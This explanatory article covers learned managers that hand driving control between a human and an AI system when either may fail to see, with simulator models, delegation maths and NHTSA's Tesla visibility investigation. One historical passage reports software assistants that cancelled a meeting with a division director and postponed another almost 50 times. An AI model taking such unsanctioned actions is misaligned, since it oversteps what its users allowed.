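# How a learned manager assigns control between a human and an AI system when either may fail to see

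## The problem of deciding who acts

A person and an AI system can sometimes do the same task, such as driving a car, but only one can have control at a time. Both make mistakes, often because one fails to detect something the other would have caught. Since about 2020, researchers have trained a third agent, called a manager, to choose between them. The manager learns from the outcomes of many practice runs which of the two tends to succeed under which conditions, and assigns control accordingly.

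Suppose a car approaches a junction in fog as another car is about to cross its path. The person at the wheel can see only 20 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about a second and a half at 13.5 metres a second (just under 50 km/h). Fog affects the AI driving system less, but mud on its forward camera leaves a blind patch in the picture. The person is the better choice to control the car if the other car will come out of the blind patch, even with such a poor view, but the AI system is the better choice if the patch covers only an empty verge.

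Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, simulated junctions much like this one in a two-dimensional world made of rectangles. No people took part; the human driver was a script, and the fog degraded its view. The AI system followed the same driving rules but had patches missing from its view, so the two drivers differed only in what they detected.

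The manager decides who is in control and never steers or brakes itself. Each assignment is a delegation, and the agent given control is the controlling agent. The context is the set of conditions that affect sensing: fog, mud on the lens, light and the colour of the other car. An episode is one run, from the start until the car reaches its goal, hits something or runs out of time. Both drivers are at risk of a sensing failure, which occurs when an agent does not detect or recognise something that matters to the task, even if it would have responded well to it.

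### One driver at a time

In the foggy car, control is exclusive, so one agent steers and the other has no influence on the wheel. Plenty of research on automated driving is instead about shared control, in which both agents steer at once.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 drivers performed a series of overtaking manoeuvres under both shared and exclusive control. In the shared version, the automation and the driver turned the same steering wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In the exclusive version, which the paper calls traded control, the automation's authority dropped to zero as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and returned only after the driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. In every automated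 trial, the automation at some point followed a path into a motorcyclist without giving any warning. The more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The drivers were a small and rather uniform group from one university, and George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary.

Under shared control, an automation that has missed a motorcyclist keeps steering towards him, and the driver has to physically overpower it. Exclusive control lets the manager remove whichever agent has missed the hazard from the wheel. The other agent then steers alone, so if the manager chooses wrongly, no one else is steering to counteract the mistake.

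However, the traded control system that George and colleagues built has no manager. The driver takes over by grabbing the wheel, and a driver who has not noticed the motorcyclist will not grab it.

Authors use these labels differently. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) divides shared control into "switching control" and "blending control", so a paper with "shared control" in its title may well be about systems in which only one driver has control at a time. Using "shared control" to mean only blending avoids this confusion.

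Giving advice differs from assigning control because the AI system recommends and the person still decides. Much human-AI teamwork runs this way. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of group negotiation, compares AI advisors and coaches with AI delegates that act on a person's behalf. It also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 human-AI experiments, only a small subset of which involved any structured delegation of decision authority. The large experimental literature on human-AI teams therefore offers less evidence about managers than its size suggests. Advice would be of little use at the junction, where the person would have to hear it, believe it and act on it within a second and a half.

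The manager most closely resembles a system that decides for itself when to hand over control. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines adjustable autonomy as an agent varying its own independence and transferring decisions to others, typically its human user, in key situations. Machine learning has a more recent version called learning to defer, which *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes as a model judging whether it can accept a task or should leave it to a person.

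Both approaches can work well when an agent can tell that it cannot handle the situation. Sensing failures are harder, because an AI system that has completely missed the crossing car may detect nothing unusual and so have no reason to hand over control. A separate manager can at least compare the two drivers. In the design of Fuchs and colleagues, it receives a picture of what each driver detects, along with facts such as the weather and the light. This advantage is limited because much of the manager's information still comes through the same sensors that may have failed.

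### Learning from reward

The studies train the manager with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Writing the manager's rules by hand would quickly produce a long list because the rules need so many exceptions. For example, a rule to choose the AI system in thick fog might not apply when the camera has a large blind patch, unless the patch lies to the left and the car is turning right.

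The standard vocabulary, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, starts from an agent that interacts with an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, for instance the positions and speeds of the cars. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for getting from states to actions. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that stands for how good or bad the result was. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to that policy:

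$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s₀ the starting state, R(sₜ, aₜ) the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and 𝔼 the average over all possible random outcomes. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value. Because the sum runs to the end of the episode, an action that lowers the reward a little now but prevents a crash later gives a higher total.

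Nobody tells the learner which action was correct, and the reward may come late. Fuchs and colleagues deliberately give their manager only one reward per episode, at the end. Scoring each delegation as it happened would require knowing beforehand which driver was right for each moment, which is what the manager is supposed to learn. Having only one reward makes learning harder, because even the shortest runs at their T-junction take about 165 time steps, and the manager may change the driver at any of them.

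The manager also has to try the option that currently looks worse now and then (exploration), while mostly using what it already knows (exploitation). Suppose it gives the person control at its first foggy junction and the car gets across by luck. If it repeats whatever worked, it may never discover that the AI system would have been much safer. A bad experiment on a road can cause a collision, which is a strong reason to do the early learning in a simulator, where it wastes only a few seconds of computing.

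The usual mathematical framework for this problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

The plain Markov decision process also assumes that the agent can observe the state, which it cannot do at the foggy junction. The crossing car is part of the state whether or not anyone detects it, and the same grey image may come from an empty road or from one with a car 30 metres away. Murphy describes a more general framework, the partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only observations that depend on a hidden state. A manager that relies on what two drivers with limited perception can detect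 faces this kind of problem, even when its designers use methods built for the plain version.

### Actions that are agents

The manager chooses whether the person or the AI system has control, whereas an ordinary driving agent chooses between braking and carrying on. Whichever one the manager picks then brakes or fails to brake.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, made this precise. At each step the manager takes in the state s and who was in control a moment ago, and names an agent d. That agent picks an action a according to its own policy, p_d(a | s), and the world moves on to a new state with probability p(s′ | s, a). The manager does not choose a. From where it stands, the effect of naming agent d is

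$$P(s' \mid s, d) = \sum_{a} p(s' \mid s, a)\, p_d(a \mid s)$$

The equation sums the consequences of every action agent d might take, weighted by how likely d is to take it. The behaviour of the two drivers is therefore part of the manager's environment, just as the friction of the road is.

In an invented example, the chance of a collision is 2% if the controlling agent brakes in time and 70% if it does not. In this fog, the person brakes in time in 40% of cases. The AI system, with the mud off to one side, does so in 90%. Giving the person control therefore means a collision risk of 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.70, or about 43%, compared with about 9% for the AI system. If the mud is instead where the other car will appear, the AI system brakes in time in only 10% of cases. Its risk rises to about 63%, and the person becomes the right choice, even though the junction and both drivers' skill are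 unchanged.

A manager can learn to make these choices without a concept of a brake. It needs only a way to distinguish the two positions of the mud and enough episodes to learn what usually happens when each agent drives.

The equation also shows the limits of the manager's control. The manager can only choose between the actions its agents would take, so if neither agent would brake, it cannot make the car brake. Because the agents are part of the environment the manager has learned about, a tired driver or a software update can make its estimates wrong even if the road has not changed. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that switching does not alter how the agents behave, and add that their results could be adapted to agents whose behaviour changes smoothly. The assumption is mild for two computer programs, but it seems much stronger for a person who has spent ten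 minutes watching the car drive itself.

The manager needs the record of who was in control a moment ago because it has to weigh the downside of changing drivers against the benefit.

### From fixed lists to learned switching

Engineers first divided work between people and machines at the design stage. Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, gave eleven statements about what people or machines do better, and designers have used versions of this "Fitts list" ever since. Such a list doesn't account for temporary problems, such as mud on a lens. Systems with adjustable autonomy instead make the decision while running, and an early attempt to learn how to make it went badly. Scerri and colleagues describe software assistants that rescheduled meetings and volunteered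 people for talks in a research group at the University of Southern California from about 2000. Each assistant learned from its user's answers when to act alone and when to ask. At first the assistants waited indefinitely for users who did not reply. After the team added a five-minute limit, one assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The team replaced the learned rule with a Markov decision process that weighed the harm from errors and delay and planned several steps ahead. In 2020, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues returned to learning, with a manager that estimates the agents' behaviour from experience, and in 2023 Fuchs and colleagues applied the idea to sensing failures.

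Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) extend the question beyond vehicles in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, which studies AI agents that write software. These agents' mistakes tend to come in clusters because one error leads to the next. The learned policy did better than leaving either the human or the agent in charge throughout, though only in synthetic experiments. The human in this study is costly but mostly reliable, so the choice is largely about when supervision is worth the cost, whereas in the foggy car the person may be the one who cannot see.

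### What has to hold for this to work

Delegation can help only when one driver fails and the other does not. If fog and mud always keep both drivers from seeing at the same time, or never affect either, even a perfect manager gains nothing. The question is how common the cases with only one failure must be, and how reliably the manager must recognise them, for delegation to help.

Even if the two pictures contain the information a manager needs to recognise them, learning to do so from one late reward per episode may be hard. A manager that does well at the junctions where it trained may also have learned something that applies only to those junctions.

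Fuchs and colleagues assume that both drivers stay as aware as they can and are ready whenever the manager calls on them. This is easy to arrange when both drivers are scripts, but a real driver needs time to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. The person and the manager may also disagree, and one of them has to give way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which considers AI agents as teammates and occasionally as managers of people, says such an agent should be assertive enough to challenge a recognised human error but still accept a valid override. At the junction, the manager may have to take control from someone who is sure the road is clear, and the manager will sometimes be wrong.

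## How people and machines fail to see

A driver who sees a car crossing ahead but misjudges its speed has made a bad decision on good information. By contrast, a mistake is a sensing failure if the driver would have braked correctly had a passenger shouted a warning in time.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes roughly the same distinction. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the carmaker Tesla, uses an industry definition that separates monitoring the road from responding to it. Monitoring includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, and preparing to respond.

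The simulator that Fuchs and colleagues built clearly separates failures to see from other driving errors. The cars follow fixed paths, and both drivers use the same rule, which only controls when to speed up and slow down. The surrounding cars do not respond to the managed car and never brake for it. If it hits one of them, its driver must have detected the other car too late or not at all.

Real software blurs the line between sensing and deciding, because a recognition program usually produces a degree of confidence and an engineer has to decide how much is enough for the car to react. Raising that threshold reduces braking for shadows but makes the car more likely to ignore real vehicles. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes affected how often the software misses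 things. Because of the threshold, a car could hit a vehicle that its cameras had partly picked up. It makes sense to call this a sensing failure too, since the manager can respond the same way, by giving control to the other agent.

### Missed, misread and unnoticed

Mud on a lens can hide a crossing car, causing a missed detection. In a recognition error, the car is in the picture but the software misinterprets it, for instance by merging a grey car with the grey road behind it. Fuchs and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a small sticker could stop a system from recognising a stop sign. Wiping the lens fixes a missed detection caused by mud, but recognition errors can occur even when the picture is clean.

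An agent can miss an object, and it can also fail to notice that its view is poor. People in fog usually know that they are seeing badly, although they don't know what the fog is hiding. Simple software can detect that a camera has lost power, because the camera sends no picture. A camera facing a low sun still sends a picture, but with a washed-out patch that may or may not hide a car. When an agent misses both the object and the poor view, the failure is silent.

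Eyes and cameras rely on much the same light, so fog, glare and darkness can impair a person and a camera-based AI system at the same time. Other problems impair only one of them, such as mud on the camera or the person's glance at a phone. Delegation depends on complementary failures, which are failures that affect the two agents in different contexts.

A human and an AI system can also both fail to see in clear weather. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the car's driver-assistance system on. Investigators have not confirmed that it was on. If his account is right,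 the driver and the software missed the same car for different reasons. The two failures may still be connected, because people tend to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly.

### Blocked views and fog in a simulator

Fuchs and colleagues give each driver a sensing region, an area around the car that can reach a different distance forwards, backwards and to each side. They add masks, which are patches of this region that the driver cannot see into. A mask can be right next to the car, in the middle of the region or at its outer edge.

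The simulator shows the road from above. If a mask covers half of another car in this view, the driver is half as likely to detect that car at that moment. If it covers the whole car, the driver cannot detect the car until movement uncovers part of it. A small mask at the far edge does little harm, because the other car comes out from behind it while there is still time to brake. A larger mask leaves less time between detection and impact.

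For fog, the simulator mixes the picture with a soft grey, adding more grey the further away a point is. The share of the original picture that remains at distance x is

$$f(x) = e^{-x/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\delta}{\ln \gamma}$$

The experimenter picks a reference distance δ and the visibility γ that should remain there. These two numbers determine α, which sets how quickly the view fades. Each point in the foggy picture is a mix of the original, with weight f(x), and grey, with weight 1 − f(x). The average of f over the area of the other car also scales the likelihood of detecting it.

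Suppose half the visibility remains at 20 metres (the simulator measures distance in pixels, but metres are easier to picture). Then α = 20/0.693, or about 28.9 metres. Every further 20 metres halves the visibility again, so 0.25 remains at 40 metres. If a mask also covers half of a car 20 metres away, the likelihood of detecting the car is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A driver looks more than once, of course. Ten independent looks, each with a likelihood of 0.25, would detect the car with a likelihood of

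$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

This is too optimistic, partly because there isn't time for ten looks. At ten looks a second, a car moving at 13.5 metres a second covers more than 12 metres between the first look and the last. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes another 13 metres. If the other car is stationary and 20 metres away, only the first six looks leave enough room to stop, even for a driver who reacts instantly. Allowing for the fog thinning as the gap closes, six independent looks give a likelihood of about 0.86.

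The larger problem is that the looks are not independent, because the same fog and the same mud on the lens are still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 0.25 is an average over two equally common kinds of approach. Each look has a 0.45 likelihood of detecting the car in thinner fog and a 0.05 likelihood in thicker fog. Ten looks then detect the car almost every time in the thinner fog but only 40% of the time in the thicker fog, or about 70% overall. In the extreme case, where the driver either sees the car at the first look or never does, ten looks still detect it only 25% of the time.

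Looking again helps when a driver missed something by chance, but does little when the cause of the miss persists. A second driver can then help, provided the cause doesn't affect both of them.

### Darkness and a blindness to colour

Fuchs and colleagues model night much as they model fog, but with black instead of grey. The headlights light up a trapezoid in front of the car. The experimenter sets how far it reaches, how wide it is at the bumper and how quickly it widens. Everything inside it looks as it would in daylight, while everything outside fades with distance. A real headlight beam weakens gradually, but in the simulator a car can go from murky to fully visible in a single step. They describe the result as a reasonable demonstration and do not claim that it matches real conditions perfectly.

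To imitate recognition errors, they make the AI system "blind" to a chosen colour. The closer another car's colour is to this one, the more likely the system is to miss the car. A computer stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and the simulator measures the distance between two colours as

$$D = \sqrt{\left(2 + \tfrac{\bar r}{256}\right)\Delta R^2 + 4\,\Delta G^2 + \left(2 + \tfrac{255 - \bar r}{256}\right)\Delta B^2}$$

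Here ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the differences in red, green and blue, and r̄ is the average of the two red values. Dividing D by its largest possible value, about 765 (the distance from black to white), gives a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the system cannot see the other car at all, and the risk of missing it falls as the number rises.

The simulator uses an object's colour after fog or darkness has altered it, so fog can make the object either harder or easier for an AI system to recognise. For example, a system might be blind to the grey of the fog itself, (191, 191, 191). In clear air, that grey is 477 away from the red of a car coloured (200, 0, 0), or 0.62 of the maximum distance. When only a quarter of the visibility remains, the car turns a dull pink and the distance drops to about 119, or 0.16 of the maximum. If the system is instead blind to the car's original red, it misses the car completely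 in clear air, but the same fog raises the distance to 0.47 of the maximum and makes the car easier to recognise.

In one scenario, Fuchs and colleagues choose fog levels that shift the other car's colour towards the blind colour or away from it. Colour is a crude substitute for the causes of error in a real recognition program, which may involve a combination of shape, angle and background. But errors triggered by colour, like real recognition errors, can occur in perfect visibility and last for the whole approach.

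The experiments combine these models as follows.

| Scenario | What can make the human driver fail | What can make the AI system fail |
|---|---|---|
| Day | A mask | A mask |
| Fog | Fog | A mask |
| Night | Darkness beyond the headlights | A mask |
| Colour | A mask | The colour of the other car |
| Fog and colour | Fog | The colour of the other car, as altered by the fog |

For each scenario, Fuchs and colleagues looked for settings at which a driver working alone succeeded and others at which it crashed. They then paired the drivers so that both, one or neither could succeed. They made the fog thick enough to cause a crash in the simulator and did not fit it to measurements of a real road. The simulator also treats the two drivers separately, so the designers decide whether a context affects one or both.

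### Real fog and real sensors

The shape of the fog curve is sound, because in evenly spread fog an object's contrast against the horizon falls exponentially with distance (Koschmieder's law). Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 86 metres when α is 28.9 metres. Visibility under a kilometre counts as fog, so this fog is very thick.

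The step from contrast to detection is harder to defend. The simulator makes detection fall in proportion to contrast, which probably makes nearby cars too hard for a person to see. A driver in this fog has only a 50% chance per look of detecting a completely unmasked car 20 metres away, yet by the meteorologists' definition a large dark object would still be just visible at more than four times that distance. A grey car without lights is harder to make out than a dark shape against the sky, but most people would see it at 20 metres with half its contrast left. Human vision works more like a threshold, with detection close to certain while contrast is well above what the eye needs and dropping steeply below that. In real fog, a car therefore tends to appear rather suddenly, and the danger is that it appears too close for the driver to stop.

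The AI system's sight depends on its sensors. Fog and glare impair cameras much as they impair eyes. Lidar, which measures distances by timing pulses of laser light, emits its own light, so it works in the dark. Fog, however, weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If half the light survives the 20 metres to the other car, only about a quarter survives the round trip. The droplets also reflect some light themselves, which clutters the picture.

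Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Raindrops are much closer to that size, so heavy rain weakens the waves more. Darkness and glare don't affect radar. Its picture is coarse, so it is better at detecting an object than at recognising what it is.

In the table's plain fog and night scenarios, the weather and light do not affect the AI system's view. This is therefore fairly realistic for a car with good radar, but wrong for a car that relies on cameras alone, because fog that blinds the person may well blind the AI system too. A manager trained only on these scenarios would learn to trust the AI system in conditions where a camera-only system may be failing.

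Crash records show that bad visibility is common enough to worry about. Fuchs and colleagues cite US government data for 2016 to 2020 showing about 39,700 injury crashes in fog and similar weather, about 18,900 of them in darkness. These figures don't show how far the drivers could see, how fast they were going or how many others drove through the same fog safely. Fuchs and colleagues found no comparable historical record for automated driving.

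Choosing a realistic δ and γ for a particular car would require measurements of how far away it detects objects in each condition. In July 2026, NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the greatest distances at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog where known. It asked for the two distances separately, which would help distinguish missed detections from failures to recognize objects. Tesla can ask the agency to treat its answers as confidential, so the figures may never become public.

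### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The request is part of an investigation into crashes in which a car's software seems to have failed to see and failed to detect that its view was poor. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does much of the driving, while the person at the wheel remains responsible for watching the road and taking over. No manager assigns control between the person and the software, so whether the person takes over in time depends on what they notice and on any warning from the car.

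In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

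In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Tesla's FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether there had been other similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed. When the agency closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, involving one death and one injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

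The software missed the vehicle ahead. It also failed to detect that its view was poor, or detected this too late for a warning to help. If it had detected this in time, a warning could still have prompted the driver to take over.

Tesla's own analysis suggests that its update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Tesla had said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. NHTSA has since asked for the tests behind this claim.

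NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. In the opening document, NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system.

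In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have realised that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone.

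This evidence doesn't show how often FSD fails to see. Calculating a failure rate from nine crashes in a fleet of more than three million vehicles would require knowing how far the cars drove in fog and glare, but NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage only by driving mode and vehicle model. There may also have been more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

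NHTSA's summaries do not establish what the drivers could see, which is the missing fact that would be most useful to a manager. If the sun or dust had hidden the vehicle ahead from them as well, handing over control earlier would have achieved little unless it also made them slow down. If they could have seen the vehicle but were not looking, or were trusting the software to deal with it, then the drivers and the software had complementary failures, and a timely change of control might have prevented the crash.

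Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes, the alerts to drivers and the reduction of false detections. The defect remains an allegation. In October 2026 Digital Trends described the engineering analysis as under way, and the trade publication Transport Topics notes that this stage could provide the basis for a recall.

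## When choosing between two fallible agents beats both

The best a manager can do by delegating is perfect selection, which means always picking an agent that succeeds in the present context, whenever there is one. How much perfect selection improves on the better agent working alone depends on how often each agent succeeds where the other fails.

Suppose that the manager makes one choice per trip. Both drivers would succeed in a share B of trips, only the human in a share H, only the AI system in a share A, and neither in the rest. The human alone completes B + H of the trips and the AI system alone completes B + A, while perfect selection completes B + H + A. The gain over the better solo agent is therefore

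$$(B + H + A) - \max(B + H,\; B + A) = \min(H, A)$$

Neither share can be negative, so perfect selection is always at least as good as the better solo agent. It is strictly better only if H and A are both above zero, meaning that each driver completes some trips that the other would fail. If the AI system completes every trip that the human would, the manager may as well leave it in control. A mediocre driver can still be a valuable partner if it completes some trips that the better driver would fail.

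Two invented pairs of drivers show the difference between evenly matched and unequal partners.

| | Evenly matched pair | Unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 50% | 60% |
| Only the human succeeds | 20% | 25% |
| Only the AI system succeeds | 20% | 5% |
| Neither succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Human alone | 70% | 85% |
| AI system alone | 70% | 65% |
| Perfect selection | 90% | 90% |

### The accuracy a manager needs

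A real manager makes mistakes, but they matter only in disputed cases, where exactly one driver would succeed. If both would succeed or both would crash, either choice leads to the same result. Let q be the probability that the manager picks the right driver in a disputed case. It then completes B + (H + A)q of the trips, and it beats the better solo agent only if

$$q > \frac{\max(H, A)}{H + A}$$

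With the evenly matched pair, the manager's success rate is 50 + 40q per cent. A random manager has a q of 0.5 and completes 70% of the trips, the same as either driver alone, so any manager that chooses better than chance is an improvement. With the unequal pair, the rate is 60 + 30q per cent, and q has to exceed 5/6 to beat the human alone. A random manager completes 75% of the trips, ten points fewer than the human alone. Even a manager that is right in 80% of disputed cases completes only 84%, one point fewer than the human.

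A manager that always chooses the human meets the 5/6 requirement exactly, because the human is the right choice in 25 of every 30 disputed cases. Each correct switch to the AI system then gains a trip, and each wrong switch loses one. If the manager switches in three disputed trips out of every hundred, and the AI system is the right choice in two of them, the team completes 86% of trips. The manager can therefore miss most of the cases where the AI system would have done better and still improve on the human, as long as more than half of its switches are correct.

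*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the corresponding result for decisions that draw on both a person's answer and an AI system's. If the final decision always follows an answer the two share, it beats both of them exactly when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the decision follows the person, and the AI system is right in more than half of those where it follows the AI system.

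### Failures with a common cause

If each driver fails on 30% of trips, a team with perfect selection completes between 70% of trips, if the drivers always fail together, and 100%, if they never do. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of trips, and the team completes 91%.

Two drivers on the same road are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose a third of trips are foggy, and each driver fails on 70% of foggy trips and 10% of clear ones, or 30% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both fail on 49% of foggy trips and 1% of clear ones, or 17% overall. Perfect selection would then succeed on 83% of trips, compared with 91% if the failures were fully independent.

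A different AI system might handle fog well but low sun poorly, failing on 10% of foggy trips and 40% of clear ones. It would still fail on 30% of trips overall, but both drivers would fail together on only 5%, so the success rate with perfect selection would rise to 95%.

The two pairs differ even more in what a manager could achieve in practice. A manager whose only input is the weather can complete 90% of the trips by giving the sun-sensitive AI system control in fog and the human control in clear air. With the pair that fog affects equally, the weather doesn't help the manager choose, so it completes 70% whichever agent it picks, even though perfect selection would complete 83%. To get closer to 83%, it would need information that distinguishes one foggy trip from another.

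More generally, let c stand for everything the manager can tell about the context, and let p_H(c) and p_A(c) be the two drivers' chances of success given c. If P_H and P_A are their overall success rates, then

$$\max(P_H, P_A) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_H(c),\, p_A(c))\big] \;\le\; B + H + A$$

The middle term is the best result a manager can achieve with those clues. It can never be worse than the better agent's result alone, because the manager could ignore the clues and always choose that agent. For the pair with complementary failures, the three terms are 70%, 90% and 95%. For the pair that fog affects equally, they are 70%, 70% and 83%. The guarantee holds only if the manager knows the correct chances, and a learning manager has to estimate them.

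### Why the more confident agent may be wrong

Following whichever driver is more confident can produce worse decisions than always following the less accurate one, even if both drivers are calibrated. A driver is calibrated if, when they give an 80% chance that a car is crossing, a car is crossing in 80% of those cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that the same problem can arise with any fixed rule that turns two calibrated agents' estimates into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same agent.

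An invented set of 100 approaches to a junction shows how this can happen.

| Number of approaches | Human's estimate that a car is crossing | AI system's estimate | Is a car crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both drivers are calibrated. Each estimates an 80% chance of a crossing car on 75 approaches, 60 of which have one, and a 40% chance on another 25, 10 of which have one. Alone, each would judge 75 of the 100 approaches correctly. The 80% estimate is the more confident one, because a 40% chance of a car means a 60% chance that the road is clear. Whenever the drivers disagree here, the more confident one is wrong, so a manager that follows confidence judges only 60 approaches correctly. A manager that had learned from past disagreements to follow the less confident driver would judge 90 correctly.

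The manager has to see both drivers' estimates alongside the outcomes to detect this pattern, because neither driver's own record reveals it. Peng and colleagues argue that methods for combining opinions succeed because they either rely on independent errors or learn how the agents' predictions jointly relate to the outcomes. Their theorem allows one exception: it is safe to leave one agent in charge and let a calibrated second agent overrule it only when completely certain of an obvious mistake. The theorem proves that every other such rule does badly in some situations, but not how common those situations are.

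### Changing drivers during a trip

A manager that can choose only one driver per trip cannot help if both drivers would fail somewhere along the way. Suppose a car first meets a grey vehicle that the person sees clearly but the AI system cannot distinguish from the road. The car then enters fog, where the AI system's radar detects a stopped van that the person cannot see. The person alone always hits the van and the AI system alone always hits the grey vehicle, so a manager that has to choose one of them at the start also fails every time. A manager that gives the person control for the grey vehicle and the AI system control for the van can succeed every time.

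The inequality still holds, but now applies to each hazard separately. Take a trip with ten hazards, where each driver misses 5% of hazards and all the misses are independent. A driver working alone completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such trips. A manager that chooses perfectly between the drivers once per trip completes about 84%. A manager that chooses perfectly at every hazard completes more than 97%, because the trip fails only if both drivers miss the same hazard.

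Mistakes also accumulate over a trip. A manager that picks the right driver in 80% of the disputed hazards completes about 80% of these trips, well above a solo agent's 60% but below what a perfect choice at the start would achieve.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues let the manager choose at every step, so its possible policies include leaving the human or the AI system in control throughout. The best switching policy therefore cannot be worse than either agent alone, even after counting the penalty for switching. In simulations, the manager that Fuchs and colleagues trained avoided collisions whenever one of the drivers could succeed. But switching takes time. If the grey vehicle and the van are two seconds apart and the handover takes four, the switching team crashes as well.

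### Experiments with people and AI systems

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many experiments to find out how often real teams of humans and AI systems beat both of their members. Their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, followed a plan they had registered in advance. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI system alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they selected 74, with 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons.

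The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread, with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people working alone, the human-AI combinations had a g of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large improvement. Compared with whichever partner did better alone, they had a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so giving the whole task to the better partner would have worked better on average.

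The average includes both gains and losses. The combination beat both partners when the human was the better one (g = +0.46), but fell short of the AI system when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). Tasks with fixed options to choose from, which made up about 85% of the comparisons, showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, had a g of +0.19, but this figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

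One research team kept the AI system's accuracy, the screen layout and the pool of participants the same across several tasks. The AI system scored 73% both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI system's help, people's scores rose from 81% to 90% on birds and from 55% to 69% on reviews.

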